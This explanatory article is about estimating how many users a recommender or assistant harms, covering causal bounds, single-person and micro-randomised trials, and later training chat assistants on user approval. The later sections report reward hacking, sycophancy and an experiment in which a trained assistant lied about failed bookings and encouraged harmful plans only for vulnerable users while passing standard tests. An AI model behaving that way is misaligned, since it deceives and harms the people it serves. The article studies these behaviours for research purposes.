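Feed A must now have harmed at least 1.6% of all users, even though the average improved. The maximum share it could have harmed is still 18%. Splitting users into groups lowers that maximum only if one group mostly sleeps badly on both feeds, because feed A could have worsened the sleep of few people in that group. For example, if 10% of users had only a 20% chance of sleeping well on each feed, the maximum would fall to 12%.

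The operator can also use this split to assign feeds. If it keeps late-night users on feed B and gives feed A to everyone else, 83.6% of people sleep well, the minimum fraction harmed falls to zero, and the maximum falls to 12.6%.

### Estimating the bounds from real data

Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, extends this to many user features at once, such as age, location and past behaviour. A model predicts each person's chance of a good outcome on each feed from her features x. If these chances are μ₀(x) and μ₁(x), the bounds are averages over all users:

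minimum = E[max(0, μ₀(x) − μ₁(x))]

maximum = E[min(μ₀(x), 1 − μ₁(x))]

He proves that no method can get a narrower range from the same data. The range shrinks to a single number only if, for every kind of user, the outcome is certain on at least one of the feeds.

Putting noisy predictions straight into these formulas can make a harmless system look harmful. Suppose feed A affects nobody, and the operator compares the feeds in 100 groups with a typical error of five percentage points in each. By chance, some groups will seem to do worse with feed A and others better. The formula for the minimum includes the falls but not the rises, so it will give a result of at least 2% of users harmed by feed A.

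Kallus's method avoids this by using some users to learn which kinds of people do worse on feed A, and the others to measure how much worse that group does. The two sets then swap roles. If the model picks the wrong group, the estimated minimum will be too low, but apart from sampling error, the estimate won't show harm that isn't there.

Kallus tried the method on a French experiment that gave unemployed people standard benefits, counselling from a public provider or counselling from a private one. The outcome was whether they found work within six months. Switching everyone from private to public counselling would have slightly raised the average. Without information about the participants, the minimum fraction harmed was zero. With information recorded beforehand, it was above zero even after allowing for sampling error, so some people must have been better off with the private provider.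 The method can't identify them, but Kallus suggests looking first at the kinds of people whose predicted outcome gets worse.

Dividing sleep into good and bad also throws information away, since someone who drops from nine hours to seven and a half doesn't count as harmed. But if any loss counts, the range of possible values for the share of people harmed can become very wide. Suppose four people sleep 5, 6, 7 and 8 hours on feed B, and the experiment finds the same four values on feed A. Perhaps nobody's sleep changed, or perhaps three people each lost an hour and the fourth went from 5 hours to 8, so feed A may have harmed anywhere from 0% to 75% of them. With a thousand people who all sleep different amounts, the maximum would be 99.9%.

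### Separating the paths to harm

Yan, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Path-specific harm decomposition*, calculate bounds for such outcomes and divide harm by how it comes about. Feed A might cost Dana sleep by keeping her on the app after midnight, or by showing her upsetting videos earlier in the evening. Let Y(A, M(B)) be her sleep if she had feed A but used the app after midnight only as much as she would on feed B. Then:

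- feed A harms her *directly* if Y(A, M(B)) < Y(B, M(B))
- it harms her *indirectly*, through late-night use, if Y(A, M(A)) < Y(A, M(B))

The fractions of users harmed directly and indirectly don't add up to the fraction harmed overall. If half the users lose sleep directly and gain it back indirectly, and the other half do the reverse, feed A harms each user along one of the two paths but harms nobody overall.

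They applied this to Moving to Opportunity, a randomised experiment that offered low-income families vouchers to move to less poor neighbourhoods. Earlier studies had found that the vouchers improved adults' mental health on average. The table shows the estimated share of adults whose psychological distress got worse.

| Path | Estimated range | Allowing for sampling error |
|---|---|---|
| Through neighbourhood poverty | 4% to 94% | 0% to 97% |
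| Through anything else | 32% to 46% | 27% to 54% |
| Overall | 34% to 48% | 31% to 52% |

Yan and colleagues conclude that the vouchers harmed at least 27% of participants in ways unrelated to neighbourhood poverty. That conclusion needs more support. A range only 14 points wide is possible only if the voucher almost completely changed how distress was distributed among people with the same background, which an offer of housing seems unlikely to do. A simpler method gave 13% to 64% overall on the same data. The figures count any worsening of distress as harm, however slight. Separating these harms from those that came through neighbourhood poverty also requires assuming that nothing unmeasured affects both where people live and how distressed they are, which randomising the vouchers can't guarantee.

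### Should harm count if nobody can detect it?

Statisticians disagree about whether the fraction harmed should guide decisions at all. *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (Sarvet and Stensrud, 2024) addresses this disagreement through an example from Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl about a treatment for a deadly disease. In a randomised trial, the treatment lowers men's death rate by 28 percentage points. Mueller and Pearl combine the trial results with records of men who chose for themselves whether to take the treatment, and calculate that 21% of all men would die with it but live without it. They argue that only reasoning about both potential outcomes of the same person reveals this harm.

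Sarvet and Stensrud reply that the records also show what each man would have chosen, which Mueller and Pearl's comparison of averages left out. The treatment raises the death rate by 70 points among the 30% of men who would have declined it, and lowers the rate by 70 points among the rest. Ordinary group averages therefore reveal the same harm, and a doctor can also use them to see whom not to treat.

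They prove that this agreement holds for all trials of this kind, with or without such records. If the data show that a treatment harms someone, they also show that it does harm on average in some measurable group. In the sleep example, the minimum rose above zero only because late-night users did worse on average.

This leaves the harm that is consistent with the data but can't be proved from them, such as the rest of the 18%. Kallus argues that a change with zero average effect can't be called harmless, because it may help half the people and hurt the other half. Someone who thinks that helping one person doesn't make up for harming another has good reason to care whether it did. The statistician Philip Dawid, whom Sarvet and Stensrud quote, objects that no real-world measurement can show which type a person belongs to, so we can't learn anything relevant about the real world from the types.

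Sarvet and Stensrud have the better argument about how to choose between two feeds. An operator can protect late-night users, but not people it can't tell apart from others. But the maximum still limits what the operator can honestly claim. If 80% of users sleep well with one feed and 82% with the other, the operator can't say that feed A harms almost nobody.

Their example also suggests that researchers running any platform experiment could easily ask people beforehand which feed they would choose. The seven-week study of X's algorithm had this information from its records of which feed people had been using. The algorithm changed political views only among those who had been using the newest-first feed.

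### A simulated city where both outcomes are visible

In a simulation, researchers can run the same person's day twice. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) simulates a city of 250 travellers who choose a restaurant, park or concert after work. Each outing's value is the enjoyment minus the cost of getting there. The recommender learned from feedback for 59 days. The researchers then compared each traveller's outing on day 60 with the same traveller's outing in a matching run without recommendations, and averaged the results over five versions of the city.

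| | Ordinary recommender | Recommends only if expected regret is low | Recommender that knows everyone's tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse off | 39.7% | 31.3% | 27.8% |
| Better off | 43.8% | 51.8% | 53.4% |

The ordinary recommender raised the average value of an outing from 0.052 to 0.089 and reduced the share of outings that weren't worth the trip from 41.5% to 36.7%. In an A/B test, this would have looked like a success. The bounds calculated from those two percentages would have put the share of people who went from a good outing to a bad one between 0% and 36.7%. The simulation's figure of 39.7% is higher partly because it also includes good outings that became less good.

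The low-regret recommender made suggestions only when it expected people to do about as well as they would with their best option. As a result, the share of people who were worse off fell by about a fifth (roughly 30% according to the paper's conclusion).

These percentages come from simulated users, so they are weak evidence about real recommenders. They also depend heavily on luck. If a recommender replaces one restaurant with another that is equally good on average, about half of its users will have a worse evening. Even the recommender that had everyone's tastes as data left more than a quarter of users worse off, partly because it didn't account for traffic.

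The harms to Dana that matter are the ones that recur over many evenings. She lives through each evening only once, but she has hundreds of them, so repeated measurement is useful.

### Searching for harmed groups

Most researchers who want to go beyond the average start by dividing people into groups. The average effect among people with features x is:

τ(x) = E[Y | feed A, x] − E[Y | feed B, x]

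Searching through many groups can reveal harm, as it did for late-night users, but it will also produce false alarms. Suppose feed A has no effect and a researcher checks 20 separate groups, each with 200 people per feed. There is a 64% chance that at least one group will show a statistically significant effect. On average, the worst-looking group will appear to lose 0.19 SD, about as much as the heaviest users really lost in the earlier example of concentrated harm.

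One remedy is a stricter significance threshold. Dividing the usual 0.05 by 20 gives 0.0025, which requires about 1.9 times as many people to keep the same chance of detecting a real effect. Another remedy is to search for groups in half of the data and test only the one or two most worrying groups in the other half.

Researchers often find a significant effect among girls but not among boys, and conclude that girls are more vulnerable. They should test the difference between the two effects directly. If the groups are the same size, detecting a difference as large as the average effect takes four times as many people as detecting the average effect.

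Carry-over is a small problem for this method because each person keeps one feed throughout the test, and any effect of earlier feeds is present in both groups. A more serious problem is that the policy changes as the recommender keeps learning. It may learn faster about some groups than others, so the people feed A harms in March may not be the ones it harms in June. An operator should repeat the test on the current version before acting on an old result.

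### Asking the same people many times

In *experience sampling*, people answer short questions on their phones several times a day. *The effect of social media on well-being differs from adolescent to adolescent* (Beyens, Pouwels and colleagues, 2020) used this method to look for a separate effect for each person. For a week, 63 Dutch teenagers aged 14 and 15 reported six times a day how happy they felt and whether they had used social media in the past hour.

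On average, the teenagers felt neither better nor worse after passive use, meaning looking at content without posting or messaging. But the model's estimates of the effect on individuals ranged from −0.24 to 0.68, on the same scale as a correlation. The researchers counted estimates between −0.10 and 0.10 as no effect. By that rule, 46% of the teenagers felt better after passive use, 44% felt no different and 10% felt worse.

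These percentages are much less certain than they seem, because each teenager gave only about 34 answers, and a correlation based on 34 answers has a margin of error of roughly ±0.34. The model reduces this noise by pulling each person's estimate towards the group average, but a lot remains. Vuorre, Johannes and Przybylski (2025), in *Three objections to a novel paradigm in social media effects research*, reanalysed the data and found that only one of the 63 teenagers had an effect clearly outside the range too small to notice. That effect was positive, and the other 62 results were inconclusive.

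Their second objection concerns the share of all teenagers who feel worse. Pulling the individual estimates towards the average makes people look more alike than they are. Vuorre and colleagues therefore used the model's own estimate of how much people vary. On the seven-point happiness scale, the average association with passive use was +0.17 and the standard deviation across people was 0.42. They took 0.14 points as the smallest change a person would notice. If the associations follow a bell curve, the share of people below −0.14 is:

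Φ((−0.14 − 0.17) / 0.42) ≈ 23%

Here Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. The individual estimates had a standard deviation of only 0.27, which would give about 13%, close to the original 10%. The corrected share of teenagers who feel worse is more than twice the published one, with a 95% interval from 8% to 39%. The corrected share also assumes that effects follow a bell curve, and 63 people are too few to check that. If 2% of teenagers reacted very badly and the rest hardly at all, this method would probably miss the 2%.

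Johannes, Masur and colleagues also argue, in *How should we investigate variation in the relation between social media*, that studying variation around the average to describe individuals is less informative than it could be. Vuorre and colleagues would rather look for characteristics that explain why people differ.

A more basic problem is that the study did not randomise anyone. A teenager may scroll because she is bored, or because she is relaxing with friends. The platforms also included WhatsApp, where much of what people read comes from friends rather than a ranking algorithm.

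#### Do the effects last?

If a study could identify the teenagers whom social media harms, schools and parents could focus on helping them, but only if the same teenagers remain vulnerable. In *Changing or stable?*, Pouwels, Beyens and colleagues (2024) followed 297 teenagers for three weeks in late 2019 and another three in June 2020, after the first Covid lockdown.

The teenagers' average happiness was stable between the two periods, with a correlation of 0.73, but their estimated reactions to social media were not. The correlation between periods was 0.11 for the estimated effect on happiness, 0.25 for the effect on self-esteem and 0.05 for the effect on how close they felt to their friends. For happiness, 51% of the teenagers moved between positive, negative and no effect, and only 3% had a negative effect both times.

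The effects may change substantially over time, as Pouwels and colleagues conclude, but noise would produce the same pattern. The teenagers completed an average of 97 surveys in the first period and 73 in the second. With that many answers, a separate estimate for one person has a margin of error of about ±0.2, while the cutoffs between categories were ±0.05, so someone whose reaction never changed could easily have switched category. The researchers also changed how they asked about time on social media. Whether or not the effects really change, a school shouldn't use three weeks of such data to decide which pupils need help.

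Carry-over affects these studies in two ways. Someone who is happy at one o'clock will probably still be happy at three, whatever she does in between. Pouwels and colleagues adjust for this by including her previous answer in the model. They can't adjust for harm that spreads over the whole day. If a feed makes Dana sleep badly and she feels worse all day, her mood will be equally low whether or not she has just used the app, so the study would find no effect.

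Most experience-sampling studies compare use and mood at the same moment and find no overall association, as *Bidirectional Associations of Adolescents’ Momentary Social Media Use and Negative Emotions* notes. Such comparisons can't rule out harm that builds up slowly. The recommender's policy also changes over time. Between November and June, Instagram's recommender had seven more months of each teenager's behaviour to learn from, so any change in a teenager's reaction could be partly due to a change in her feed.

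### Trials with one person

In a *single-person trial*, also called an n-of-1 trial, a researcher randomly assigns each of one person's days or weeks to one of two treatments. Dana could get feed A in some weeks and feed B in others, without being told which. The difference in her average sleep between the two sets of weeks estimates the effect on her.

The sample-size formula from earlier applies, with nights in place of people. If Dana's sleep varies from night to night with a standard deviation of one hour, detecting a half-hour effect takes about 63 nights on each feed, or four months in total. Detecting a ten-minute effect would take more than three years. Both would take longer if one bad night tends to follow another.

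Many such trials together can show how much people differ, which an ordinary A/B test can't do. The spread of the individual estimates combines real differences with noise:

(spread of estimates)² = (spread of true effects)² + (noise)²

Suppose 500 people each spend 28 nights on each feed. The noise in each person's estimate is then about 16 minutes. If the estimates have a standard deviation of 20 minutes, the true effects have a standard deviation of about 12. Suppose feed A reduces sleep by 3 minutes a night on average. If the effects follow a bell curve, 16% of people actually lose more than 15 minutes a night. A researcher who counted the people whose estimated loss exceeded 15 minutes would report 27%.

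Carry-over weakens this design. If Dana loses 30 minutes a night on feed A and half of that loss continues through the following week, the measured difference between alternating weeks will be only 15 minutes. Researchers can leave out the first days after each switch, which works for effects that fade quickly. If feed A gives her a lasting habit, no practical gap between the feeds is long enough, and separate groups are the better design.

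The recommender can also carry over what it learns. If Dana watches pranks late at night in a feed A week, feed B may show her more pranks the week after. The operator would have to keep a separate profile of her for each feed. It would also have to freeze both models during the trial, or at least randomise the order of the feeds within each pair of weeks so that gradual changes affect both about equally.

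### Randomising several times a day

A *micro-randomised trial* repeatedly randomises a small action for each person. It suits questions such as whether a notification at 11 p.m. delays someone's sleep that night. The best-documented examples come from health apps that use reinforcement learning to choose when to send messages.

Ghosh, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Did we personalize?*, describe HeartSteps, an app that encourages people with high blood pressure to walk more. Its trial had 91 users. Five times a day, the app either sent a suggestion to be active or sent nothing. The reward was the logarithm of the number of steps the user took in the next 30 minutes. For one week the app sent suggestions with a fixed probability of 25%. After that, a separate learning algorithm for each user set the probability, using this model:

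reward = what the user would do anyway + (1 if sent, 0 if not) × advantage of sending + noise

The advantage depended on the user's location, how much she had used the app, how variable her recent activity had been, and how many messages she had recently received. The algorithm updated its estimates every night. It was more likely to send a message when the estimated probability that the message would help was higher, but the chance of sending one always stayed between 20% and 80%. Because every decision was partly random, researchers could still compare similar moments with and without a message.

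Researchers can't measure the effect of messages on a user by simply comparing the user's average steps with and without them. Suppose messages have no effect, and a user takes 2,000 steps on active days and 1,000 on quiet days, with equal numbers of each. If the algorithm sends messages on 80% of active days and 20% of quiet ones, the user averages 1,800 steps with a message and 1,200 without, so the messages seem to add 600 steps. To correct for this, researchers record the probability of each decision and give more weight to the unlikely ones, so that active and quiet days count equally in both averages.

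The choice of learning algorithm can also affect whether a repeat of a trial would support the same conclusions. *Replicable Bandits for Digital Health Interventions* (2024) simulated Oralytics, an app that prompts people to brush their teeth, with 100 people and 140 decisions each. It compared an algorithm that strongly favours whichever action currently looks better with one that changes its probabilities smoothly. Both earned about the same reward, but conclusions were more likely to hold up in a repeat trial with the smooth one. A few lucky early results can lead an algorithm that jumps between actions to a very different policy.

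Carry-over is part of what these trials measure. A message at noon may work less well if the user has already ignored two that morning, so the estimated effect holds only for people who receive messages about that often. HeartSteps tracked this with a running total called the *dosage*:

dosage now = 0.95 × previous dosage + 1 if the app has sent a message since the last decision

A message therefore still counts for about 60% of its original weight two days later. When the algorithm estimated that sending another message would do harm later, it required a larger expected benefit before sending it. This is a rough way to make a short-sighted algorithm take later effects into account, and it can't account for a user who slowly comes to hate the app. Likewise, a trial that randomises Dana's notifications every night could show that they delay her sleep, but not whether a year of them damages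 her health.

### Testing whether personalisation is real

After the HeartSteps trial, the algorithm seemed to have learned that some users almost always benefited from messages. Ghosh and colleagues wanted to know whether this could have happened by chance. An algorithm that acts on its early guesses can produce a convincing pattern even if there is nothing to learn. They tested this by rerunning the algorithm in a world where messages had no effect:

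1. Fit the model above to one user's real data.
2. Set the advantage of sending a message to zero.
3. Run the learning algorithm again from the beginning with new random decisions, keeping the user's real circumstances and the unexplained ups and downs in her activity.
4. Repeat this 500 times for each user, and count how often the results look as striking as the real ones.

To test whether a single feature such as location mattered, they removed only the part of the advantage that depended on that feature. They left out users with too little reliable data.

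| Pattern in the algorithm's forecasts | Users in the real trial | In the simulated trials |
|---|---|---|
| Messages nearly always help, or nearly always don't | 18 of 63 | More extreme in about 20% of trials |
| Messages nearly always help | 17 of 63 | Never as many |
| Messages nearly always don't help | 1 of 63 | Always more |
| Benefit depends on how variable recent activity was | 39 of 60 | Never as many |
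| Benefit depends on location | 7 of 12 | Never as many |
| Benefit depends on use of the app | 4 of 43 | More |

The algorithm probably learned that messages help many people. For 13 of the 18 users with a striking pattern, chance rarely produced anything similar. But when the test assumed that messages had no effect, the algorithm always classed them, by chance, as useless or worse for more than one user. The one actual user in that category is therefore no evidence that messages discouraged anyone.

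The HeartSteps designers had expected app use to matter, and the test gave them reason to reconsider how they measured it. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (2024) applied the same kind of test to Oralytics. It examined three situations in which the algorithm seemed to have learned something, and in one of them the apparent learning looked like chance.

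The test accounts well for a changing policy, because it reruns the whole learning process. It accounts less well for carry-over, because only the dosage changes with the new decisions. Everything else about the user stays as it was, even though earlier messages may have affected how much she used the app. Ghosh and colleagues also assume that their model of the reward is correct, and they describe the method as exploratory.

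Real personalisation isn't necessarily good for the user. HeartSteps learned what makes people walk in the next half hour, and a video app could learn just as reliably what keeps Dana awake. To test for harm, an operator could simulate users whose sleep doesn't depend on the feed, rerun the recommender on them, and compare the number who seem to lose sleep with the number in the real data. This requires a recommender that makes some choices at random and records their probabilities, so an operator whose feed always shows the top-ranked video would have to add some randomness before the trial starts.

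## Chat assistants trained on user approval

HeartSteps learned from people's step counts, whereas a chat assistant can learn from the buttons under its answers, which record whether someone liked an answer but not whether it helped. Suppose Dana tells an assistant that she has quarrelled with her sister and asks who was right. She may press thumbs up if the reply takes her side, but the company that runs the assistant won't find out whether the sisters made up.

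### How a reaction becomes a reward

Meta's engineers have published a detailed account of this kind of training. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used the heart reactions that people leave on messages from the company's chatbot, Meta AI. The method has four steps:

1. Collect a million answers, along with the conversation that led to each one, and record whether the user left a heart. Only about 0.1% of messages get one, so the team picked extra examples until hearts made up 10% of the data.
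2. Train a *reward model* on these examples to predict the probability that an answer will get a heart. It can then score answers that no user has seen.
3. Have the assistant write four answers to a prompt, score them, and train it towards the best one.
4. Do the same with two other reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, which learned from the judgements of paid annotators.

The team trained three versions that differed only in the weight on hearts, then randomly assigned real users to them. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

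| Weight on hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The last column shows an example of *reward hacking*, which means raising the reward in a way the designers didn't want. People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to get one. The version with the highest weight began to say goodbye for no reason, sometimes in every message.

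Other flaws in the reward are harder to notice than needless goodbyes. The reward model was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where people may rely on the assistant emotionally.

Han and colleagues treat hearts as a sign of satisfaction, partly because new users who left more of them were more likely to still be active a week or two later. But this link is only observational, like the one between long sessions and quick returns at Pinterest, and the test did not measure any outcomes in users' lives.

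### Why people approve of answers that don't help them

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives several reasons why user approval is an imperfect guide. People like answers that confirm what they already think. They usually rate an answer before they have seen its consequences. They may not see everything the assistant did, such as a failed attempt to book a flight. A few may reward harmful answers on purpose.

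Training can reward an assistant for harming a minority of users even if most users give sensible ratings. In a made-up example, 2% of users approve when the assistant encourages a harmful plan, while the others prefer honest advice.

| What the assistant does | Approval from the 2% | Approval from the 98% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone honest advice | 40% | 70% | 69.4% |
| Encourages everyone | 90% | 20% | 21.4% |
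| Encourages only the 2% | 90% | 70% | 70.4% |

The third policy earns the most approval, so training will tend towards it if the conversations contain clues about who belongs to the 2%. The operator would see average approval rise by one point. Splitting the results by type of user wouldn't reveal the problem, because approval rises most among the users the assistant harms.

### Targeting in a simulated experiment

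Williams and colleagues tested whether training would produce such a policy. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already been through safety training. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, and a second language model rated its replies as those users would. The researchers then trained Llama on the best- and worst-rated conversations, using an algorithm called KTO. KTO needs only examples labeled good or bad, such as by a thumbs up or thumbs down, rather than comparisons between two answers to the same question.

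They built four settings:

- **Therapy:** the user wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and likes being encouraged. The assistant learned to encourage it.
- **Booking:** the booking tool fails, but the user can't see that. The assistant learned to lie that the booking had worked, or to question whether the trip was a good idea.
- **Advice:** the user is unsure about trying something harmful and, if she does, enjoys it and rates later replies more highly. The assistant learned to leave out the risks.
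- **Politics:** the user's question reveals her opinions. The assistant learned to agree strongly, even with extreme ones.

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. It resembles user tampering in feeds, but these conversations had only one or two steps, so the assistant didn't need a long-term plan. Training on conversations of up to ten steps was unstable and did not make the behaviour much worse.

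Every user in those runs rewarded harm, which is unrealistic for therapy, so the researchers repeated the therapy setting with only 2% of users who rewarded harm. The background descriptions implied that these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the others were independent. The assistant learned to encourage harmful plans among the 2% and to behave properly with nearly everyone else. The result held even when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

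Standard tests for toxicity and for *sycophancy*, meaning excessive agreement or flattery, often showed little change after training. When 2% of users rewarded harm, the trained model scored no differently from the original. A general test is unlikely to include the clues that set off the harmful replies.

Two remedies had mixed results. In the therapy setting, adding safety examples barely reduced the harm, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data. The added examples improved the model's scores on standard tests, so it looked safer than it was. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, this stopped the assistant from lying, but it talked people out of booking instead, which is harder to detect.

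No real users took part in the experiment. The researchers' instructions determined what the simulated users would reward, and Williams and colleagues themselves call the advice setting unrealistic. They argue that the result still matters as long as a small minority of real people would reward harmful answers. They add that an experiment on real users would be costly and possibly unethical, and they cite work by Wen and others in which training on human feedback produced models that misled real annotators.

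This is a good answer to the claim that it couldn't happen, but it doesn't show how easily it would. Real feedback is scarce. If susceptible people make up 2% of users and leave hearts as often as everyone else, they would account for about 2,000 of the 100,000 hearts in Meta's training data. Most of those would be on ordinary answers about recipes or homework, and a reward model might not learn a harmful pattern from the few that remain.

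A developer can check for targeting by giving the assistant the same request many times, changing only what the conversation reveals about the user. If a lonely, trusting user gets worse advice than a confident one, the developer should look at what the training rewarded.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI explained what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

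OpenAI's update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Before the launch, automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users.

The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

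OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although it had discussed the risk for some time. Its A/B test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and the ratings were already part of the reward. The new model's higher approval therefore showed that the training had worked, but not that users were better off. To learn more, OpenAI could have asked users in both groups a week later how they had acted on the advice and whether they regretted it. It could also have had reviewers read a sample of replies to people who were angry or upset.

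The company has since promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release, even when A/B test results look good.

The episode is weaker evidence about the thumbs reward itself, because the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that each looked helpful alone may have combined to cause the problem. OpenAI thinks they weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Its account doesn't include a comparison with the same update without the thumbs reward, or an estimate of how many people the model harmed.

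### Looking for harm in real conversations

An operator can also search its conversations for signs of harm. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for three ways a conversation could leave someone with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions that don't fit their own values.

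To protect users' privacy, language models rather than people classified the conversations. A small model first removed those that were clearly irrelevant, such as most coding help, which left 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each type of risk in each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. The rates come from a summary by Anthropic.

| Type of risk | Example of a severe case | Rate of severe cases |
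|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The assistant confirms that the government is plotting against the user | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgements | The user trusts only the assistant to tell right from wrong | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases were far more common, occurring in between 1 in 70 and 1 in 50 conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate risk of some type, compared with under 1% of those about software. At a rate of 1 in 1,300, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 77,000 severe cases of the first type daily.

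Sharma and colleagues call what they measured disempowerment *potential*, because they could see only single conversations. If a user asks the assistant to write a message to her sister, the transcript doesn't show whether she sends it or whether it says what she means. If the assistant confirms a user's conspiracy theory, the user may already have believed it just as firmly. The study also has no baseline, so its rates can't be read as the fraction of users harmed or used to calculate bounds on that fraction.

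The researchers also searched for signs that the risk had become real, such as a user saying she had sent a message and regretted it. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. These figures probably miss many cases, since few people return to a conversation to report what happened. They could also include people who would have done the same thing without the assistant.

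The team studied approval in a separate set of over 500,000 conversations that people had rated. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three types got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was below average when users seemed to have acted against their own values, but above average when they seemed to have adopted a false belief, perhaps because they didn't know it was false.

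The method itself partly explains the fall in approval. The researchers used expressions of regret, among other signs, to identify distorted actions, and someone who has just expressed regret is unlikely to press thumbs up. The result for distorted value judgements is even less reliable, because the researchers found no confirmed example to check that classifier against.

Users' high ratings for risky conversations suggest that training only on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would encourage such conversations. Developers usually train on a broader reward, so Sharma and colleagues also tested one of Anthropic's reward models, which the company had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. For each of 360 invented prompts, they had Claude write up to 32 answers and picked the one the reward model scored highest. This didn't make disempowering answers much more or less common.

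Among the rated conversations, moderate and severe risks became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't tell whether the models changed, the users changed, or different people started leaving ratings.

### Why rare harms are hard to count

Even a good classifier makes many mistakes when it looks for something rare. Its *sensitivity* is the share of real cases it catches, and its *specificity* is the share of other conversations it correctly leaves alone. If p is the share of conversations that are real cases, then:

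share of alarms that are right = sensitivity × p / [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

Suppose the sensitivity is 90%, the specificity is 99%, and 1 in 1,300 conversations is a severe case. These accuracy figures are only illustrative. Out of 1.3 million conversations:

| | Number | Flagged by the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Severe cases | 1,000 | 900 |
| All other conversations | 1,299,000 | 12,990 |
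| Total | 1,300,000 | 13,890 |

Only about 6% of the alarms are correct. An operator that counted alarms would report a rate of 1 in 94, about fourteen times the true rate. If it stepped in after every alarm, it would interrupt fourteen people needlessly for each person it was right to interrupt.

Anthropic's study reduced this problem by removing most conversations first, but didn't eliminate it. A rate of 1 in 1,300 across all conversations, including those removed, means the larger model rated roughly 1,140 of the 110,233 remaining conversations as severe for distorted beliefs. If it wrongly gave that rating to 1% of the 110,233, those errors alone would account for about 1,100 severe cases.

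In a check against one person's ratings of 50 conversations, the classifier gave the same rating 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. But even if it raised no false alarms in 50 harmless conversations, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 6%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 harmless conversations with no false alarms.

Most of the errors were off by only one level, so many false alarms were probably moderate cases rather than harmless chats. The method also misses some cases. In a separate check, the first filter removed about 12% of the conversations that had a moderate or severe risk or warning sign. Sharma and colleagues say their method gives a broad picture rather than precise rates, so the figure of 1 in 1,300 is best read as a rough estimate.

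The most direct remedy is to have people check a random sample of the flagged conversations, with the users' permission, and report how many are real cases. A second classifier can also help. If it were as accurate as the first and made unrelated mistakes, 86% of the conversations that both flagged would be real cases. But two language models reading the same text may well make the same mistakes, so the actual improvement would be smaller.

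Classifier errors matter less when an operator compares two versions of an assistant, since both groups have about the same number of false alarms, but the errors still add noise. Detecting an increase from 1 in 1,300 to 2 in 1,300 would take about 31,000 conversations per group with a perfect classifier and 366,000 with the classifier in the example. A large operator has enough conversations for either.

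### Experiments on flattering advice

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, ran two randomised experiments on how sycophantic advice affects people. They first gave 11 models posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, using only posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of these cases.

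In the main experiment, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with an assistant set up to be either sycophantic or not. On seven-point scales, people with the sycophantic version rated themselves about 1 point more in the right and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher, trusted it more, and were more willing to use it again. An experiment with 804 people and invented conflicts found larger effects in the same direction.

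People preferred the answers that made them less willing to apologise, so a reward based on their approval would favour the less beneficial answers. However, people reported only what they intended to do, right after a single conversation. In the experiment with invented conflicts, the answers without flattery followed the community's view that the person was in the wrong, so criticism rather than flattery may explain part of the difference in willingness to apologise.

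*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer, longer trial that separates the two. The researchers assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or to no assistant. Those with an assistant discussed personal problems with it twelve times over three weeks.

| Outcome | Sycophantic compared with neutral |
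|---|---|
| Satisfaction with real-life social contact (1–7) | 5.51 instead of 5.70 (0.20 SD lower) |
| Preference for friends and family over AI for advice (1–7) | 0.37 points smaller |
| Time spent with other people | No significant change |
| Feeling understood by other people | No significant change |

The three assistants didn't differ in their effect on people's emotional wellbeing. In a separate study of 500 people who tried all three, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They said it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

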